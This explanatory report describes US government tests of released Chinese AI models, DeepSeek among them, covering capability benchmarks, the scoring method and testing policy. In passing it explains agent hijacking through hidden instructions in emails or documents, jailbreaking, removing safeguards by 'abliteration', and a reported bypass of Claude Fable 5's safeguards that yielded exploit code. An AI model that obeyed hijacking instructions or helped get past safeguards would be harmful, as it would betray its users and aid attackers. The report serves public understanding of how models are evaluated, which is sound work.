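# Government evaluations of AI models already released, including the US assessments of DeepSeek

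## Who tests released AI models for governments, and why

Government evaluations of released AI models are technical tests that a public body runs on AI systems people can already use or download. The best-known series comes from the United States, where a small centre in the Commerce Department published five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, beginning with three from the company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. The centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) throughout that period, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

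CAISI's testers measured how well the models write software, solve mathematics problems and break into computer systems. In some of the assessments they also tried to make the models do harmful things, compared prices, counted downloads and checked answers against the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The findings matter to firms deciding whether to build products on a Chinese model, security officials who need to know what an attacker can download, and politicians who want to know whether the US is ahead of China. The US government, which runs these tests, is itself competing with China in AI.

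### Open weights and safeguards

A large language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that determine how the model responds to any input. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough computing hardware can download it, run it privately and modify it. A closed-weight model stays on the servers of its developer or a commercial partner, and users send requests to it over the internet, often through a programming interface (API). Most leading American models are closed-weight. The models in the US assessments, which the reports label "PRC models" after the People's Republic of China, are open-weight, although the testers published their findings on one, Kimi K3, four days before its developer's deadline for releasing the weights.

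Developers guard against misuse at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusals and cautions trained into the model, so that it declines, for example, to write ransomware. System-level safeguards are filters and classifiers that a provider runs alongside the model to scan requests and answers for forbidden content. A person who downloads open weights gets only the model-level safeguards, and can remove those by altering the weights, for example with a technique called abliteration. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from a Beijing company, presents its misuse results as a lower bound because the tests measured only how much help a user could get by wording requests in the right way, not by altering the weights.

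In the same assessment, to measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with system-level safeguards switched off, since a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. To measure security and resistance to misuse, it used American models with those safeguards on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in both cases, as it would for someone who downloaded it and ran it on their own machine. Each arrangement is reasonable for its purpose, but the safety comparison is between American models with their providers' filters and a Chinese model without added filters.

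CAISI queried the American models through cloud services and ran the Chinese models' weights on its own cloud servers. It did not test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek sell, and it warned that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

### Benchmarks and reference models

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. CAISI has used one called SWE-Bench Verified from the start. It consists of real faults and requests from public software projects; the model has to change the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Because the tasks are public, a model may have been trained on them and may score well from memory. Testers therefore also use held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line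 program in a different programming language and hidden tests check the new version. The "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles, falls in between because a few outside parties may have seen it, as CAISI (2026) noted when it used the set to test DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In many of these tests the model works as an agent, which means it repeatedly uses software tools to take an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. Agents are vulnerable to what the reports call agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that the agent reading it works for the attacker instead of its user. Chatbots mostly lack this weakness. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user words a request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse.

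A score means little without a comparison, so CAISI also runs the same tests on other models, called reference models. For the first DeepSeek evaluation it chose four American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. What the comparison shows depends on the reference model. Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5, which was a closed flagship, shows who is ahead. The comparison with gpt-oss is more useful to someone choosing which model to download, because gpt-oss has open weights.

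Testers sometimes use an explicit rule to choose which models to compare. For a price comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI excluded every American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Readers can inspect such a rule, though a different rule could have selected a different model.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

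The American centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created inside NIST to study the risks of advanced AI and advise on reducing them. Its early evaluations included tests of unreleased American models, which it ran jointly with its British counterpart under voluntary agreements with the developers.

On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk quoted him complaining about censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift of focus towards the potential of commercial AI, with the evaluation of safety and vulnerabilities continuing.

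The unit's name changed again in autumn 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* (2026). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). All five assessments of Chinese models appeared earlier, under the name CAISI.

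The US center is small for the breadth of its duties. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI. UK AISI also began in 2023 with "safety" in its name, and it worked with the US center on one of the five assessments, that of Kimi K3.

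### The mandate of July 2025

CAISI's instructions on Chinese models come from the AI Action Plan, the national strategy that the White House published on 23 July 2025 as *Winning the Race*. The text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), discusses Chinese models in two widely separated places.

In a passage on free speech and American values, the White House told CAISI to conduct research and, "as appropriate," publish evaluations of frontier models from China. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. The evaluations are meant to cover censorship and how far the models follow CCP talking points.

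The other passage concerns national security. CAISI was to work with the security agencies and assess the vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that could arise when American businesses and critical infrastructure use adversaries' AI systems. These included possible backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone who knows the trigger can set off. The White House added that the evaluations should cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

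Only the passage on censorship mentions publication, and the words "as appropriate" leave room for discretion. In its September 2025 release, NIST described the plan more broadly, as directing CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models. It omitted both the limit to political content and the words "as appropriate". This matters because most of what CAISI went on to publish, from coding scores to hijacking tests, falls under the security passage, where the White House asked for assessments but didn't ask for their release.

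The mandate thus covers both safety and competition. The White House's official page for the *AI Action Plan* lists the evaluation of national security risks under the plan's third pillar, alongside exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In the plan, the White House also calls for leading American open-weight models, arguing that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". The government therefore wants users to choose American open-weight models, and its centre tests Chinese ones for weaknesses.

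Keeping the two subjects together makes practical sense because the danger of a freely available model depends partly on how capable it is, and the importance of a security flaw depends on how many people use the model. A body that measured refusals without knowing a model's capability or adoption could say little about its risk.

Rivalry can push conclusions in different directions. An official who wants to show that America leads has reason to stress a Chinese model's low scores, while one who wants to warn of a threat has reason to stress its high ones, and the same cyber benchmark can serve either purpose. But the joint mandate does give the centre a standing interest in the outcome, which is explicit in the current list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Besides running evaluations, the staff are to represent US interests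 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

### The published assessments

Between September 2025 and July 2026 CAISI published these assessments of released Chinese models:

| Published | Model | Developer | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Capabilities, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaking, CCP narratives, adoption |
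| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Capabilities, censorship in four languages, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Capabilities in five domains, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Overall and cyber capabilities, agent hijacking, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (jointly with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI | Cyber capabilities, and whether safeguards blocked offensive cyber work |

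Coverage varies across the five evaluations, so readers often can't track one property across every model. The first evaluation was the broadest, with 19 benchmarks and a section for nearly every item in the mandate. Cyber capability is the only subject that all five cover. Only the 2025 assessments cover political content, and the reports on agent hijacking are almost ten months apart.

The testers also worked at different speeds. DeepSeek R1 had been public for about eight months when its evaluation came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published the findings on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). For Kimi K3, the interval was a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was correspondingly narrow, and the institutes said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

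No later assessment in the series had appeared by late November 2026. The centre's page, by then under its new name, still featured its GLM-5.2 assessment as news. ABC News reported in early November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

### Where rivalry could affect a conclusion

Political interest could enter an assessment at four places, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

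Small technical decisions by testers can change a model's score. On the mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, recommends. CAISI's testers used that prompt, and they reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they were running the model properly. Careless or hostile testers could have skipped both steps, and readers of the final chart would not have noticed.

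Accurate measurements can still mislead if the choice of tests and reference models favours one side. CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, which rules out picking them by their results. The set may still not be a fair sample of what users need. CAISI's mandate also determined part of what it tested, since the White House asked for a test of Chinese political narratives but not for an equivalent test of American ones.

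The choice of which results to publish can also skew the picture. All five published assessments concern Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison. Even if each assessment is accurate, the series could mislead readers about where the risks lie. Readers cannot tell from the reports alone whether it does, because that depends on any results the centre did not publish.

The last place is the official presentation, meaning the headlines, summaries and politicians' remarks. In its September 2025 release on DeepSeek, NIST put a statement by Secretary Lutnick before the key findings. Such a statement doesn't change the figures, and readers can check it against them, but many more people will see the statement than the tables.

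## How testing after release differs from testing before it

CAISI also tests unreleased models by agreement with American developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had published three assessments of Chinese models.

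A tester can put the same questions to a model before or after release, but under very different conditions. The table compares the two most common cases, a closed-weight model before release and an open-weight model after release.

| | Closed-weight model, before release | Open-weight model, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The developer has to agree | The tester needs no permission |
| Access | Often a version with fewer safeguards, plus help from the developer | The weights, but no training data and no hosted filters |
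| Time | The launch date sets the limit | No deadline, though the public already has the model |
| Repair | The developer can change the model or its filters before launch | The developer can improve the next version, but old copies stay as they are |
| Results | Government and developer see them, and may or may not publish | The government decides alone whether to publish, and outsiders can repeat the public tests |
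| Government's options | Ask for changes or a delay, or restrict access | Warn users, avoid the model itself, prepare defences |

### Testing by agreement

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that it later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

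All five developers are American companies or belong to one, and each chose to take part. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that Meta had not signed by late June 2026, when the White House was publicly urging it to submit its models.

A tester who depends on the developer's goodwill also gets access that ordinary customers don't have. NIST said that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, so that a refusal doesn't hide what the model could do for someone who got past it. Staff from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre set up in November 2024 to test AI for national security risks. The founding members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's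 *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters for subjects such as nuclear security, where a tester may need to know a secret to judge whether the model's answer comes close to it.

These agreements also concern competition with China. NIST listed several purposes for them, including voluntary improvements to the products and giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition".

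Testing before release is useful mainly because the developer can still act on the result. It can train the model further, tighten the filters, limit the first customers or postpone the launch. But the developer may also keep changing the model after the test, and the findings would then describe a version nobody uses. In November 2025, for example, UK AISI published alignment tests that included a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A tester who downloads published weights, by contrast, knows that other people have the same model.

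Governments can publish the results of testing done before release and name the model they tested. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That November they published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on 18 December they published one of OpenAI's o1.

CAISI's published series contains only Chinese models, partly for an innocent reason. A company that lends an unreleased model has trade secrets to protect, while CAISI owes Z.ai or Moonshot AI no confidentiality and can publish what it likes. But the o1 evaluation shows that a government can test an American model with the developer's consent and still publish the results, so the terms of access can't explain the whole imbalance.

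### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created another way for the government to access unreleased models, with the security agencies in charge. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

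The benchmarking process measures advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies have to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Because only cyber capability counts, a model with dangerous biology capabilities but mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the definition.

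Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen their defences. Under the order, this period runs up to the planned release to those partners, so the public launch may come later, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release. Nothing in the same section may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

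An earlier draft from May allowed a window of up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out, so 30 days is enough for a broad set of tests, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix a serious fault and for the government to test again.

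The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST. BGR noted that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of the consultation process.

Trump classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, so observers expected to be able to read the framework. The White House finished it by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then decided to show the details only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that outsiders didn't know whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner, a question of interest to UK AISI. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White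 House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September.

Keeping the test secret is defensible, because a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold. That risk doesn't justify hiding the rules on access or the criteria for trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the evaluations first, and that cleared agencies keep the final decision.

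None of this helps much with testing Chinese open-weight models. The NSA could download the weights and run its benchmark on them, but the 30-day window applies only if a developer volunteers, and a Chinese company seems very unlikely to give an American intelligence agency access to an unreleased model.

### How CAISI runs downloaded weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, testing the model mostly requires hardware and care. CAISI described its procedure in an appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment.

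CAISI's testers downloaded Z.ai's model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model comes in a 16-bit format and an 8-bit one, in which each weight takes up half as much memory. This kind of rounding, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but can make its answers slightly worse. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users.

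Next they loaded the model onto CAISI's own cloud servers and applied the settings that Z.ai recommends. These include how much text the model can take in at once, how much randomness there is in its choice of words and how long it may reason before answering. Poor settings can make a good model score poorly. For example, a model that reaches its length limit halfway through a proof gets no credit for the part it completed.

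The testers checked their installation by reproducing Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This made it unlikely that a configuration error or the 8-bit format was lowering the scores.

However, the check covers only tests in which a model answers questions. When a model works as an agent, its score also depends on the software that connects it to its tools and on how much text it may produce before the tester stops it. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably for such reasons. The American models ran under the same conditions, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute scores, although one set of tools may suit some models better than others.

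Other researchers can repeat much of this work because the GLM-5.2 weights are public, as are eight of the nine capability benchmarks in the results. The claim that the model is unsafe is harder to check because CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its collections of harmful cyber and biological questions private. Publishing these would help developers train for the tests and might help attackers.

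The American side of the comparison is also difficult to reproduce, because CAISI's capability tests used versions of the American models that lacked system-level safeguards and aren't available to ordinary customers. Even when evaluators can test a Chinese model without permission from anyone in China, they may therefore need American companies' cooperation to make the comparison.

Weights come without the training data, so a tester can't look up whether the benchmark questions were in it. The tester also can't learn from the weights about any filters on Z.ai's own service. But a tester who has the weights can alter the model and see what happens, which isn't possible through an API. CAISI didn't do this for GLM-5.2.

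### Eleven days in July: Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its website, apps and API on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). In the meantime, anyone could use the model, but only as a hosted service.

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, in the middle of this period. They couldn't yet download the weights from Hugging Face, as is usual. About two days before the deadline, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) still showed only a countdown and the number of people waiting. The institutes didn't explain how the hosting had limited which tests they could run. They updated their assessment page on 12 August, after the weights had come out, but still called the results preliminary.

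A warning on 23 July could in principle still have made a lasting difference, but only if it had led Moonshot to delay publishing the weights. The institutes had found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot could have responded by postponing the release of the weights, or by offering the model only through its own service and adding filters there. It could also have trained the model to refuse more requests, but four days, including a weekend, is very little time to do that and check the result, and users could have removed the new refusals anyway.

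The institutes were poorly placed to secure a delay, since Moonshot is not among the developers with which CAISI has announced agreements. The published assessment does not request a delay, and it did not make a strong case for one because K3 had performed well below the leading American models. In those four days, the assessment was probably of more practical use to companies planning to host K3, which could prepare their own filters, and to security teams, which learned what kind of model attackers would soon be able to run in private.

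Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, as it had promised. The weights took up 1.56 terabytes, and seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter that day (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Users could now download, modify and retrain it on their own machines, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

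Companies can still influence how the model is used after it is published. A file of that size doesn't fit into the memory of an ordinary computer, so most people will use K3 through a hosting company, which can filter requests. Moonshot's licence also requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could attach conditions. A well-funded attacker could avoid both controls by renting servers and ignoring the licence.

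### Withdrawing a model

When a government finds a dangerous flaw in a released model, its options depend mostly on who holds the weights. In June 2026 the US government withdrew a closed model from public use and allowed it back within three weeks, after a repair.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable had also undergone the kind of early testing described above. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent a combined thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch.

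Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

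Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the order's legal basis. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), describes the order as an "is informed" letter, a notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. Here the requirement applied worldwide. Ten days earlier Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing as part of his new review process, but export law still gave his administration a compulsory power over a released model.

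Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it reported blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, after what Lutnick called "significant progress" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

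Anthropic could make the fix because every request to Fable passes through servers that it or its commercial partners control. Once the new filter was running, no user could keep using Fable without it. Testing after release is therefore not necessarily too late. The Amazon researchers found a weakness that earlier testers had missed or passed over in thousands of hours of work, and Anthropic could still correct it.

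If CAISI found the same kind of weakness in GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, nobody could do the equivalent. Z.ai could publish a safer version and commercial hosts could switch to it, but people who had already downloaded the old weights could keep them and pass them on. The US government could stop its own agencies from using the model and warn everyone else. Senator Ted Budd valued CAISI's DeepSeek research for such warnings, which he said help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A warning protects a company that might have built a product on a weak model, but it doesn't stop a criminal who wants the model because it doesn't refuse harmful requests.

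Whether the June restriction was justified is disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work and that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

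The House members had asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested all models to the same standard. If Anthropic was right, the order kept foreign users from a capability they could get from a Chinese company. Restricting a closed model improves safety only while freely available models can't do the same things, and CAISI has tried to measure how long it takes them to catch up.

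## Capability benchmarks and the estimate of how far Chinese models lag

In its May 2026 report, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. For security teams, such a lag is roughly the time they have to prepare before attackers can download a model that does what only closed models can do today. Policymakers also read it as the size of America's lead. Most of the disagreement about the estimate is over which tests CAISI used and how it combined them.

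### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

V3.1 was the strongest of the three DeepSeek models in the September 2025 evaluation. NIST reported that the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

CAISI published scores for the same models again that December. On SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, so Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps were wider on two cybersecurity tests. Opus 4 led V3.1 by 30 points on CVE-Bench, and GPT-5 led V3.1 by more than 33 points on Cybench. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 and Opus 4 were about one point apart.

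By contrast, V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table and lost only on the two cyber tests. Someone choosing between the two models for ordinary programming or science questions would have had good reason to pick V3.1, at least on capability.

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model of its time but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. Most of the scores fit that judgment. K2 Thinking scored one or two points higher than V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified and no higher on Cybench. But its lead on CVE-Bench, 50.5% to 36.7%, is hard to call modest, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

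V4 Pro then became the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. In July 2026 CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI didn't estimate a lag from that result, but the two models were released about six months apart.

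The scores give little support to the idea that Chinese developers gained two months on their American rivals between April and June. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they have in common. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on CTF-Archive, a hacking test, where it scored 39% against an estimated 32% for V4 Pro.

In the meantime, CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a cybersecurity test, ExploitBench. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the change in tests.

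### How CAISI combines the results

CAISI compares models using item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. IRT uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Adding up percentages from different benchmarks is a poor way to compare models, because a point on an easy test doesn't mean the same as a point on a hard one, and not every model is tested on every benchmark.

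CAISI chose the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model. Each AI model has a capability θ, and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the AI model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If capability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if capability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. For the V4 Pro report, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to the benchmarks within each domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks doesn't outweigh one with thirty.

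CAISI makes the capabilities easier to read by reporting them on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. In the 1PL model, the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the AI model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two AI models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities. CAISI scaled the scores so that a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the other's odds of solving the same task.

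V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The gap of 460 points is 1.15 times 400, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which means GPT-5.5 solves the task about 93% of the time.

CAISI gives each of these scores a 95% margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds. The margin doesn't account for the choice of tests, which could also change the result.

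A fourteenfold difference in odds seems very large next to the percentages in CAISI's table, which average 63% for V4 Pro and 83% for GPT-5.5 when each domain counts equally. The main reason is that many benchmark tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the two models.

If V4 Pro had a 95% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 1% chance on each task in the other half, GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds, would solve 99.6% of the easy tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones. V4 Pro would average 48% and GPT-5.5 56%, a gap of eight points, although the difference in capability is as large as before. The gap in percentages is widest on tasks of medium difficulty, where V4 Pro would solve about 21% and GPT-5.5 about 79%.

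The method also lets CAISI estimate missing results. V4 Pro attempted only some of the CTF-Archive tasks, and CAISI used those results to estimate a score of 32% for the whole benchmark. This estimate is reasonable if V4 Pro would have done about as well on the remaining tasks as the method predicts, but it is less reliable than a score from a full run.

When all test takers attempt the same questions, the 1PL model estimates each one's ability from the number of correct answers, regardless of which questions they got right. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, describes this property under the method's older name, the Rasch model. The property is convenient, but it means that an AI model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths, and V4 Pro has a very uneven profile.

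IRT was also designed for exams with many students and relatively few questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually involve few models and far more tasks, and that the models' abilities may cluster instead of spreading out evenly. CAISI had 35 models, while five of its benchmarks alone contain more than 900 tasks. A more complex version of IRT would estimate more properties of every task from at most 35 results, so CAISI's preference for the simple version is sensible.

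It is unclear how the method handles PortBench, which gives partial credit, because CAISI's description covers only right and wrong answers. In May CAISI promised a fuller account of the method.

### From points to months

To estimate the lag, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It then fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI started the lines with OpenAI's o1 because that was when leading models began to reason at length before answering. The vertical distance between the American and Chinese lines is the difference in capability, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months.

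The trend lines put V4 Pro about eight months behind American models. CAISI reached the same figure by finding the American model with a similar score, GPT-5, and counting the months between the two models' releases.

The effect of a scoring error on the estimated lag depends on how fast American models are improving. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored close to V4 Pro. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 460 points higher, a gain of roughly 54 points a month. The choice of benchmarks can easily matter more than the statistical margin. An error of 28 points in V4 Pro's score would shift the lag by about half a month, while different benchmarks that raised its score by 100 points would shorten the lag by nearly two months.

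In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, the blogger tomwong001 read the chart's Chinese scores as rising from about 150 for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to 800 for V4 Pro, and found that the Chinese and American lines had similar slopes. Chinese models were improving very quickly but staying a fairly constant distance behind the American ones.

### Where V4 Pro falls behind

These are CAISI's results for V4 Pro and three American models, including GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model that CAISI chose for its price comparison.

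| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
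| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

Most of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 comes from CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro averaged 41% on these three tests, and GPT-5.5 averaged 76%. On the other six, V4 Pro averaged 88% and GPT-5.5 averaged 92%.

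The mathematics problems come from high-school competitions, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. Such tests can still identify weak models, but they can't rank strong ones. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95%, although Mythos Preview was far better at software engineering and hacking. V4 Pro's near-perfect scores therefore don't show that it is as good at mathematics as GPT-5.5, and harder problems might reveal a difference.

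CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. CAISI took them from a training platform that Arizona State University developed. In this test and in PortBench, the model works as an agent over many steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require such sustained work, but the model has to work out the rule behind each puzzle from a few examples.

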